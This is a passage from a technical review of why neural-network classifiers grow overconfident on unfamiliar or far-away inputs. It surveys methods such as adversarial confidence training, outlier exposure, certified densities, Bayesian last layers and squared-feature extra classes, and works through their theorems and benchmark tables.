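| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Neither CEDA nor ACET reduced accuracy. CEDA lowered confidence on the noise but not on slightly altered versions of it. ACET mostly fixed this problem. Both methods also worked on house numbers, where ACET raised the AUROC from 85.0% to 98.1%. On CIFAR-100 and classroom photographs they made almost no difference. Hein and colleagues observed that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are structured like the training images.

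These results are observations about particular networks, which are still piecewise linear, so the theorem about scaled inputs still applies to them. For CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median factor by which an input had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. For CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9, and for MNIST it rose from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$.

A later test reproduced the effect on noise but not the one on house numbers. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that ACET lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on uniform noise from 87% to 10%, the lowest possible value, but on house numbers only from 84% to 82%. It raised a CIFAR-100 network's confidence on house numbers from 48% to 63%. The training set-ups evidently differed, since the two studies' ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had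 different error rates, but a benefit that depends this much on the set-up is hard to rely on.

Tang and colleagues replaced the noise with artificial images that blend features of different training images. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to 13% on house numbers and from 86% to 65% on CIFAR-100 images, but its test error rose from 5.8% to 7.5%.

### Training on other photographs

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich independently proposed the same kind of training in 2018, with real images in place of noise. Their method, outlier exposure, trains the network to give every class equal probability on images from a large, varied collection. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, tested it using 80 Million Tiny Images as the collection. For a CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 87.3% to 95.3%.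 Training on noise had not helped in this kind of case.

The test was favourable to outlier exposure because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images. The network had therefore trained on photographs very similar in style to the unfamiliar ones in the test. Outlier exposure also gives no guarantee about images unlike those in the collection, or about inputs far from all images.

### Certified low confidence

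Meinke and Hein obtained a guarantee by adding a second model, which estimates how common inputs like $x$ are among familiar and unfamiliar data. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be these two estimated densities, and let $q_k(x)$ be the ordinary softmax probability of class $k$. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common overall, the final probability is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{q_k(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \tfrac{1}{K}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

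This is a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and an even split across the classes. It changes the confidence but never the predicted class.

Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps, and Meinke and Hein force every bump in $p_{\text{out}}$ to be wider than every bump in $p_{\text{in}}$. A wider bump fades more slowly, so $p_{\text{out}}$ is always much larger far from the data, and the prediction there is close to the even split.

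Suppose each input is a single number, and the densities of familiar and unfamiliar data are Gaussians centred on zero with standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. The classifier has ten classes and assigns probability 1 to one of them at every input.

| Distance from the centre | Weight on the classifier's answer | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

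The confidence at the centre is only 0.70 because the example has one dimension. With $d$ dimensions, the narrow density is $2^d$ times as high as the wide one at the centre, so familiar images can keep almost all of their original confidence.

Meinke and Hein proved that for any $\epsilon$, no class has a probability above $(1 + \epsilon)/K$ beyond some distance from the training data. One can calculate this distance from the fitted bumps. They also derived an upper limit on confidence that holds for every input in a region around any chosen input.

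To compare methods, they took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest region around each image in which their own network's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times $1/K$. They then searched these regions for images that raised the other networks' confidence. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Outlier exposure | Certified network |
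|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| House numbers | 95.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Uniform noise | 96.8% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The certified network could not fail in the last row, because Meinke and Hein used its own guarantee to choose the regions. The row is still a useful test of outlier exposure, which detected plain noise almost perfectly but did not detect the altered noise at all. A version of ACET that started from photographs scored 99.9% on the altered noise, though it had no guarantee.

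The first two rows are observations, and the certified network does slightly worse there than outlier exposure. Its guarantee covers inputs far from the training data, and a photograph of an unseen class may not be far enough away. Tang and colleagues tested a certified CIFAR-10 network that had used photographs as its unfamiliar data. Its confidence was 10% on uniform noise but 81% on CIFAR-100 images, not much below an ordinary network's 86%.

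### Averaging over weights

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, though many other settings would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian classifier averages the predictions of many plausible settings. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that this averaging can cap confidence far from the training data, even if only the last layer's weights vary.

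Take two classes, and suppose that the weights $w$ that turn the feature vector $h$ into the gap between their logits follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The gap $w \cdot h$ then has mean $m = \mu \cdot h$ and variance $s^2 = h^\top \Sigma h$. A standard approximation to the average probability of the first class is

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2 / 8}}$$

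If there is no uncertainty about the weights, $s$ is zero and this is the ordinary softmax probability. Uncertainty about the weights shrinks $z$, which lowers confidence.

An input that moves away along a ray eventually enters its last linear region, where each feature is a straight-line function of the distance $t$. The mean and the standard deviation of the gap then both grow in proportion to $t$, so that $m \approx m_1 t$ and $s \approx s_1 t$. For large $t$ the 1 under the square root no longer matters, the two factors of $t$ cancel, and

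$$z \to \frac{m_1}{s_1 \sqrt{\pi/8}} \approx 1.6\, \frac{m_1}{s_1}$$

The ordinary network's gap keeps growing, but $z$ settles at a constant. If the mean and the standard deviation both equal $t$, the confidence approaches 0.83:

| Distance $t$ | Confidence with the mean weights | Confidence after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.821 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 |
| 100 | over 0.99999 | 0.831 |

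One can also find the limit without the approximation. Very far away, each setting of the weights gives one class a probability near 1, so the average confidence is the share of settings that predict the more common class. With equal slopes, that share is 0.84, the probability that a Gaussian variable is no more than one standard deviation below its mean.

The limit depends on the ratio of the slopes. The approximate limit is 0.69 if the mean grows half as fast as the standard deviation, and 0.99 if it grows three times as fast. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limit is always below 1, but only for two classes and under the approximation. They wrote that extending the proof to more classes is not straightforward.

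In practice they used the Laplace approximation, which takes a trained network's weights as the mean of a distribution and makes the spread wide in directions where changing the weights hardly raises the loss. One number controls the overall spread, and they chose it to give high confidence on validation images and low confidence on uniform noise. For CIFAR-10, predictions on the test images took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. Varying the weights in every layer took 100 seconds or more.

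They then tested networks with ten or a hundred classes on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000, a case that their proof doesn't cover.

| Trained on | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, Bayesian last layer | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 11.9% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 100.0% |
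| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 2.8% | 99.9% |

Kristiadi and colleagues concluded that all the Bayesian methods did well far from the data, but the last-layer method clearly failed on noise for MNIST. Almost all the sampled weights must have produced the same class for a given input. One version that varied the weights in every layer reduced confidence on the same noise to 55.6%, with an AUROC of 97.3%.

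The Bayesian last layer made little difference on ordinary photographs. For the CIFAR-10 network, AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4% on house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% on classrooms. Averaging can also lower confidence on familiar images. In a test with two CIFAR-10 classes, that confidence fell from an average of 96.3% to 76.4%.

### When the averaged networks agree

The MNIST failure fits Ulmer and Cinà's theorem, described in the previous section, that common measures of uncertainty approach fixed values as one feature grows. The theorem also covers dropout, which makes many variants of one network by randomly switching off units. An early version of the paper argued that these measures approach complete certainty, but the final version proves this only for a single network.

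Ulmer and Cinà consider this a failure because they think uncertainty should keep rising with distance, whereas Kristiadi and colleagues consider a similar result a success because confidence stays below 1. The two results are compatible because neither proof guarantees that confidence settles at a low level.

Ulmer and Cinà plotted uncertainty for classifiers trained on two interlocking crescents of points. A single network, a dropout network and a plain ensemble all had regions of constant certainty that extended indefinitely away from the data. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

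Meinke and Hein's network escapes the theorem because its probabilities also depend on the two densities, which are not piecewise linear.

### An extra class that outgrows the others

A simpler idea is to add a class for unfamiliar inputs and train it on unrelated photographs. With an ordinary logit, this class has no special advantage far from the data. Its logit grows in proportion to distance like the others, so a familiar class can still win. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, made the extra logit grow faster by squaring the features:

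$$z_{K+1} = \sum_i v_i h_i^2 + b, \qquad v_i > 0$$

Since every weight $v_i$ is positive, large features of either sign raise this logit. If the features grow in proportion to distance, so do the ordinary logits, but the extra logit grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds them all.

The toy network from the first section has features (2, 1) and logits (4, 1, 0). Suppose the extra class has weights of 0.1 and an offset of −5, and we multiply the features by $a$.

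| Multiplier $a$ | Logit for class 1 | Logit for the extra class | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4.5 | 0.936 |
| 5 | 20 | 7.5 | over 0.9999 |
| 9.1 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 40 | 45 | 0.007 |

In this example, confidence rises almost to 1 before it falls. Rashid and colleagues proved that, for any network, the probability of a familiar class cannot approach 1 as the input moves infinitely far away. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class's probability approaches 1 in almost any direction, as long as the features keep growing. Neither result limits confidence at moderate distances.

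They compared the method with others on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six more realistic sets, mostly photographs but including some noise. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95) for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Detector | Noise multiplied by 10,000 | Six realistic sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
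| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0% | 6.0% |
| Gaussians fitted to the features | 0% | 38.0% |

The 20% has a margin of error of 20 points, which is what one complete failure in five runs would produce. Squaring the features removed that risk but did not improve results on the realistic sets, where an extra class with an ordinary logit did equally well. The improvement on those sets probably comes from training on 300,000 unrelated images. The Gaussian method in the last row trains on no unfamiliar images. It is perfect on scaled noise but misses more than a third of the realistic images.

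### Layer normalisation

Rashid and colleagues also remarked that confidence does not approach 1 in networks with layer normalisation, because their logits stay bounded. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because after training it rescales by fixed amounts learned from the training data.

With layer normalisation, the limit on the logits depends on the weights of the later layers, and training could make these large. The 2025 theorem of Ziomek and colleagues addresses this by giving a limit that depends on the training data and the design of the network. It concerns infinitely wide networks that learn to predict a number by minimising squared error. If one averages over the random initial weights, the trained network's output is

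$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, \Theta(x, x_i)$$

where the training data determine the coefficients $c_i$. The function $\Theta(x, x_i)$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a training step on example $x_i$ changes the output at $x$.

In a fully connected ReLU network without layer normalisation, $\Theta$ grows with the size of $x$, and Ziomek and colleagues proved that some training sets therefore lead to unlimited outputs. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, $\Theta(x, x)$ never exceeds some constant $C$. For $n$ training examples with targets $y_i$, it follows that

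$$|f(x)| \le \frac{n\, C \max_i |y_i|}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training examples. The published bound has square roots that cannot be right, since multiplying every target by four would multiply the predictions by four but the bound by only two. The corrected version is still finite, which is what matters for the theorem.

Ziomek and colleagues also proved that, even with layer normalisation, no single limit holds for every setting of the weights that minimises the training loss. Their guarantee therefore depends on which of those settings gradient descent reaches.

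The theorem does not imply low confidence. Like averaging over weights, layer normalisation makes confidence level off, but the level can be almost anything.

The experiments measured the networks' numerical predictions rather than their confidence. In one, networks trained on small proteins predicted a structural property of larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in that property among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for networks without it, although the two performed about equally well on small proteins. Errors still grew with protein size, but less steeply with layer normalisation.

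## Why the baseline works at all, 2021

A softmax layer has no input indicating whether an image is unfamiliar, and many researchers concluded that its confidence could not indicate this either. In an appendix to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce and colleagues quote this view from ten works. One is Pearce's own doctoral thesis from the same year, in which Pearce wrote that standard networks have no built-in mechanism for becoming less certain on data unlike their training data.

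The baseline nevertheless detects unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues collected published results and found AUROCs of roughly 75% to 99%, far above the 50% expected from guessing. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. These figures make the baseline look slightly better than it is. Many are averages over several unfamiliar datasets, which obscure weak results such as Hendrycks and Gimpel's 61% on weblogs. Small gains in AUROC can also be substantial, since a rise from 90% to 95% halves the share of wrongly ordered pairs.

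Pearce and colleagues attribute the baseline's success to how training arranges the classes in the last layer and to what the earlier layers pass on to it.

### Where an input has to land

Suppose a network has two classes whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in opposite directions, with no offsets. A feature vector at distance $d$ from the decision boundary has a logit gap of $2d$, so at a distance of 3 the gap is 6 and the confidence is 0.9975.

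If 95% of familiar inputs lie more than 3 units from the boundary, the threshold that accepts them is 0.9975. The baseline then flags everything within 3 units of the boundary, which is the region between two parallel planes. It accepts an unfamiliar input 8 units away, even if no familiar input has appeared there.

With more classes, a strip of low confidence runs along every boundary, and the strips merge where boundaries meet. The last layer can flag an input only if it falls in one of these strips. The baseline therefore works only if the strips take up a useful amount of space and the earlier layers tend to put unfamiliar inputs inside them.

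### Evenly spread classes

Pearce and colleagues asked which arrangement of classes gives the lowest cross-entropy loss when a penalty limits the size of the weights. They assumed that all the classes' average feature vectors have the same length. In the best arrangement, each class then forms a tight cluster, its weight vector points at that cluster, and the weight vectors are as far apart as possible.

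The angle between them follows from a short calculation. If $K$ vectors of length $c$ spread out evenly, they cancel, so their sum has length zero. Squaring that sum gives $K$ terms of $c^2$ and $K(K-1)$ terms of $c^2 \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between any two of them:

$$K c^2 + K(K-1)\,c^2 \cos\theta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The angle is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 degrees for ten, and almost exactly a right angle for a thousand.

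This is the geometry of neural collapse, described earlier as the state that very long training approaches. Ordinary networks partly develop it. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that researchers have seen the same trend before full collapse in many designs and tasks. Pearce and colleagues measured the last layers of five trained networks, from a small digit classifier to one with 1,000 ImageNet classes. The weight vectors had similar lengths, the offsets were small and the angles were close to the predicted ones. The main exception was that the vectors for related classes, such as breeds of dog, pointed in slightly similar directions.

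Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the last layer's weights matters for detection. They trained small networks on three MNIST digits and used pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST as the unfamiliar inputs. In most of the networks, they fixed the last layer's weights and trained only the layers below. They used one even fixed arrangement and three uneven ones, which they called sandwich, stack and lopsided. In a sandwich, two classes point in opposite directions and the third sits between them. They averaged the results over three runs.

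| Last-layer weights | Test accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | 99.5% | 0.011 | 98.6% |
| Fixed, even | 99.6% | 0.014 | 98.9% |
| Fixed, sandwich | 99.5% | 0.360 | 71.6% |
| Fixed, stack | 99.3% | 0.276 | 69.5% |
| Fixed, lopsided | 99.2% | 0.079 | 73.6% |

All five networks classify digits almost perfectly, yet the uneven arrangements lose most of the ability to detect clothing. This is good evidence that the arrangement matters, because little else differed between the networks. (The stack is a partial exception. Training failed with its weights fixed, so the researchers had to change them gradually as it went on.)

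Part of the reason may be that the sandwich network often had low confidence on familiar digits, so a threshold that accepted them had to be low. Its loss of 0.360 corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.70 for the correct digit, compared with 0.99 for the network trained as usual. This can't be the full explanation, because the lopsided network gave the correct digit a typical probability of 0.92 and detected clothing about as badly, though its AUROC has a standard error of 6 points.

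Later work has supported the even directions more clearly than the tight clusters. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) fixes extra layers in an even arrangement to improve detection. But Yang and colleagues' *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites a finding by Haas and colleagues that features close to neural collapse make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate. Pearce and colleagues' experiment varied only the directions, so it doesn't show how tight the clusters should be.

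### Layers that act as a filter

Evenly spaced decision boundaries are not enough to keep a classifier's confidence low on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained a shallow network on points in a plane, and it also learned evenly spaced boundaries but still gave high confidence to points far from the data. They argue that deep networks differ because their layers filter the input.

A unit in a convolutional network compares a small patch of the layer below with a pattern of weights and responds most strongly when the two match. Training shapes these patterns to detect features that separate the training classes, such as the loops and strokes of digits. A picture of a shirt contains few of these features, so the units tend to respond weakly, which makes the feature vector short. When some units do respond, they rarely do so in the combination a real digit would produce, and the vector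 then points between the classes. Either effect usually puts the input nearer to a decision boundary.

To test this on more than one unfamiliar dataset, Pearce and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, each black or white, and trained a convolutional network on them. They drew $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) of the $2^{81}$ possible images at random and looked at the five that got the highest confidence for each digit. These images were noisy, but all had features resembling the digit.

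The result is striking but weaker than it looks. The researchers show only the top fifty images and don't report how confident the network was on typical noise. A classifier with no hidden layers would also give its highest confidence to noise that resembled its weights, so the test doesn't show that depth is responsible. The test also covers only one in every $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ possible images. A directed search can find images that random sampling misses, as Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images showed. Pearce and colleagues exclude such inputs from their claims, along with adversarial examples.

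A smaller experiment tested the effect of depth more directly, using networks with different numbers of convolutional layers. Each network was trained on either MNIST or Fashion MNIST, with the other dataset as the unfamiliar one. Accuracy soon stopped improving with added layers, but the AUROC kept rising. Units in later layers respond to larger parts of an image, and an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain a whole sleeve or loop than a short edge.

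### Strength and match

Without offsets, the logit for class $k$ is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h\| \cos\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the angle between the feature vector $h$ and the class's weight vector $w_k$. The feature norm $\|h\|$ multiplies every logit, so it acts like an inverse temperature, and a shorter feature vector always gives lower confidence. The largest cosine measures how well the features match the nearest class.

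A worse match between the feature vector and the predicted class lowers confidence only for some arrangements of the classes. Suppose three classes have weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so that the first class lies between the other two. The feature vector (1, 0) matches the third class perfectly and gets a confidence of 0.67. The vector (0.9, −0.44) has almost the same length and a cosine of only 0.90 with the third class, but its confidence is higher, at 0.70, because it also points further away from the first class.

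Pearce and colleagues state that with evenly spread classes, a lower best cosine always lowers confidence at a given norm. They offer proofs for two and three classes and an approximate argument for large numbers. The claim is right for two classes but too strong for three, because confidence also depends on how far the best cosine exceeds the second best. Suppose the weights have length 1 and the feature vector has length 10. If the feature vector lies on the boundary between two classes, with cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, confidence is 0.50. If it is instead mostly perpendicular to all the class weights, with cosines of 0.45, −0.225 and −0.225, its best cosine is lower but confidence is 0.998.

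They then combine strength and match in a simplified formula:

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\|h\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta_{\max}\right)}}$$

The formula assumes an even arrangement and weights of length 1. It also gives every class except the best a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. For ten classes it gives these values:

| Feature norm | Best cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
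| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Halving the norm or weakening the match lowers confidence somewhat, and doing both lowers it much more. The formula is a rough guide, not a way to predict probabilities. In an even arrangement the cosines must add up to zero, so when the best one drops to 0.5, the other nine must average −0.056 rather than −0.111. This would lower the last value to at most 0.64.

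No theorem guarantees that unfamiliar inputs have short or badly matched feature vectors. Pearce and colleagues observed both tendencies in 18-layer residual networks trained on five image datasets, and later studies have measured in more detail how the vectors shrink.

### Dividing the blame

The same account suggests two ways the baseline can fail. An unfamiliar input may land beyond the familiar clusters, where confidence is even higher, which Pearce and colleagues call extrapolation. Or it may land inside a familiar cluster, which they call feature overlap. No score computed from the last layer's features can separate two inputs with the same features. In one example, a network trained on three types of clothing, including ankle boots, confidently grouped handwritten digits with the boots.

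To find out which failure matters more, they trained the residual networks on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They compared confidence with two other scores, entropy and density. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, and it did slightly better than confidence. The density score doesn't use the softmax. It fits Gaussian clusters to the training images' feature vectors and flags any input that falls outside them, including one that gets high confidence because it lies far from a decision boundary.

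They therefore treated the density score's advantage over entropy as the loss caused by extrapolation, and attributed the density score's remaining errors to overlap. The table gives AUROCs, with the losses in points.

| Trained on | Confidence | Entropy | Density | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 87.4% | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
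| House numbers | 90.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 87.7% | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table has two mistakes. It lists the overlap for CIFAR-10 as 0.7, but the correct value is 10.7, which is 100 minus 89.3 and the only value that gives the stated average of 7.4. Its caption also lists the main cause as saturation, in which so many confidences round to exactly 1 that the score can't rank them. The main cause is overlap, as the text correctly states, and the table shows zero loss from saturation for all five of these networks.

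On average, overlap reduces the baseline's performance nearly twice as much as extrapolation does, which Pearce and colleagues believed went against common intuition in the field. But overlap has the larger effect only on the three sets of colour photographs. On the two simplest datasets, extrapolation has about six times the effect of overlap.

The division is also less precise than the decimals make it look. The overlap figure is a remainder, so it includes any error from poorly fitted Gaussian clusters. The researchers tuned that fit for the best AUROC, which may have made the density score look better than it is and so inflated the part attributed to extrapolation. That part also includes a separate problem, the low confidence that a network rightly gives to ambiguous training images.

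A later test distinguishes errors caused by overlapping features from errors caused by a poor score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet classifiers to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using examples of both. Even this classifier made errors on hard datasets, so some overlap is real, at least for methods that draw a flat boundary. But a standard distance-based detector improved by more than 10 points on average when the researchers kept only the directions most useful for a particular unfamiliar dataset. Pearce and colleagues' method would have counted that gap as overlap, although the features contained the missing information. A real detector can't easily use that information, because the useful directions differ from one unfamiliar dataset to the next.

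### After pre-training

Pearce and colleagues repeated the measurement with a network that had first learned to classify ImageNet. They fine-tuned it separately on satellite pictures, slides of cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean plants, again using the other four sets as unfamiliar inputs. Confidence alone now had an average AUROC of 99.0%. Extrapolation lowered this by 0.2 points and saturation by 0.3, while overlap had no measurable effect.

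They suggest that pre-training on varied images gives a network more varied features, so an unfamiliar image no longer shares all its features with a familiar class. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the datasets and the network design as well as the training. The new datasets may have made unfamiliar images easier to detect, since a tissue slide looks nothing like a cat. Without a network trained from scratch on the same five sets, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from pre-training.

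On harder tests, the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Li and colleagues used features from a very large DINOv2 model to detect images of classes that ImageNet lacks, and more than 5% error remained, which they attributed to indistinguishable features. In a smaller experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A distance-based detector got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

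Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern unrelated datasets picked without regard to the classifier, and that confidence may work less well on other unfamiliar inputs. This is because the filter removes whatever doesn't help to separate the training classes, which helps the baseline when an unfamiliar image has few of the useful features but hurts it when the image has most of them.

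They also restrict their claims to datasets with few ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues, whose work appeared at about the same time, trained a network on a mixture of ordinary digits and artificial ones that lay between two digits and had conflicting labels. The network learned to be unsure about many familiar images, and its softmax score detected clothing with an AUROC of 84%, compared with about 94% when Pearce and colleagues trained on ordinary digits. An ensemble trained on the mixture reached 97.7%, a far larger gain than the 1 to 5 points that methods designed for uncertainty usually add. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) considers both findings and supports softmax confidence only where the stakes are low.

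### The reply to the distance theorem

Hein and colleagues had proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 1. Pearce and colleagues accept the proof but question whether a classifier is likely to receive such inputs.

Multiplying an input by some number multiplies its feature vector by roughly the same number, or exactly the same number if the network has no offsets. The norm grows but the direction hardly changes, so the features match the nearest class about as well as before. In the simplified formula, the unfamiliar input with a norm of 5 and a cosine of 0.5 had a confidence of 0.70. Multiplying it by four raises the norm to 20 and the confidence to 0.99996, above the familiar input's 0.9996.

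The theorem is compatible with the baseline's success because it concerns inputs scaled up by a large factor, whereas a photograph from another dataset usually produces weaker features that match the training classes less well.

Pearce and colleagues think plots of two-dimensional data have misled people. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an unusual point is to move it outwards, and many such points are just scaled-up training examples. Two coordinates also give a network little to extract, so it cannot develop any filtering. With images, multiplying the pixel values just makes the picture brighter, and they question whether a classifier should reject a digit for being too bright. They add that images, text and audio have limited ranges, so scaling up these inputs poses no obvious problem.

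This reply is convincing for ordinary photographs, and it fits Hein and colleagues' finding that confidence was lower on other datasets than on familiar images. But a limited range of pixel values doesn't rule out extreme confidence. Their noise images, clipped to valid pixel values, still got very high confidence. The reply depends on the fact that such images are rare in practice.

In hospital records, a machine fault or a typing error can multiply a measurement by ten or a thousand. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, simulated such errors in intensive-care data by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by factors from 10 to 10,000. Most of their models became more confident as the values became more abnormal.

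In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) repeated the test with three kinds of network that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The table gives the baseline's AUROC on eICU, a collection of records from many American hospitals, averaged over 100 choices of feature.

| Network | One feature × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40.5% | 27.1% | 14.2% |
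| Residual | 49.4% | 35.1% | 16.8% |
| Transformer | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% |

A score of 14.2% means that the corrupted record gets higher confidence than the normal one in about six of every seven pairs. The transformer does better as the error grows, but in a two-dimensional example its confidence still rose in some directions away from the data.

The reversal also occurred with real patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-IV, another collection of intensive-care records, and used eICU patients as the unfamiliar inputs. The baseline's AUROC was 13.4% for the fully connected network, which was usually more confident on the unfamiliar patients than on the familiar ones. Overlap between the two groups' features was not the cause, because a detector that measured distances between the same network's feature vectors reached 98.9%.

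## Weak features on unfamiliar inputs, 2022 to 2025

A classifier learns features only from its training data, so given a photograph of an unknown animal, it can only compute how strongly the image activates the features it learned for known ones. In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that methods for detecting unfamiliar objects from a classifier's outputs work mainly because these objects lack familiar features, and hardly at all because they have new ones. Pearce and colleagues' filtering account had suggested much the same a year earlier, but Dietterich and Guyer tried to measure the effect feature by feature.

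They studied the largest logit, which is closely related to the baseline's score. A logit is a weighted sum of features, so one can calculate how much each feature contributes to a low score. They first counted the features with activations above 1 in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those six classes had about ten such features, while images from the other four classes had about six.

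### Blurring the object

That count doesn't show whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as birds, boats and trains, and tested it on seven others, such as cats, buses and sofas. They blurred the object in each familiar image, left the background sharp and recorded which features changed, since those features must depend at least partly on the object.

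They then compared unfamiliar images with the average familiar one. In the image with the lowest score, the features that depend on the object lowered the logit by about 7.5, and 6.2 of this came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, features of this kind explained nearly all the variation in the score.

The detector's AUROC on these images was only 67.1%. When the familiar objects were blurred too, the AUROC fell to 54.0%, so the classifier could barely separate a blurred familiar object from a new one. Dietterich and Guyer take this as evidence that a detector will wrongly flag familiar objects that are partly hidden, since hiding an object also removes its features.

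They also predicted that training on extra classes would improve detection by making the features more specific. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and ten others as unfamiliar, the AUROC was 75.7%. Adding the remaining 80 classes to the training data raised it to 88.6%, even though the score used only the original ten logits. This fits the hypothesis, but the second network was also trained on nine times as many images, which could have improved its features in other ways.

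### A new object beside a familiar one

A detector that only measures familiarity can miss a new object when a familiar one is in the same image. As an example, we can assume that each feature in the toy network from the first section records its strongest activation anywhere in the image.

| Image | Features | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object | (2, 1) | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
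| New object | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.95, 0.2, 0.05) | 0.53 |
| Both objects | (2, 1) | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 |

The baseline could flag the new object if it appeared alone, but when the familiar object is in the same image, the new one has no detectable effect on the features. Dietterich and Guyer predicted this failure but did not measure it, because their blurring experiment excluded images with several objects. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

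A classifier can also mistake a new object for a familiar one because the two look very similar. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this failure the "familiarity trap".

### Drifting towards a blind guess

Weak features alone don't determine what a network will output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, outputs tend to move towards what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input.

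The blind guess depends on the loss:

| Loss | What the network predicts | Best blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
| Squared error | The reward for each possible action | The average reward for that action |
| Gaussian | A number and its likely spread | The mean and spread of all the training labels |

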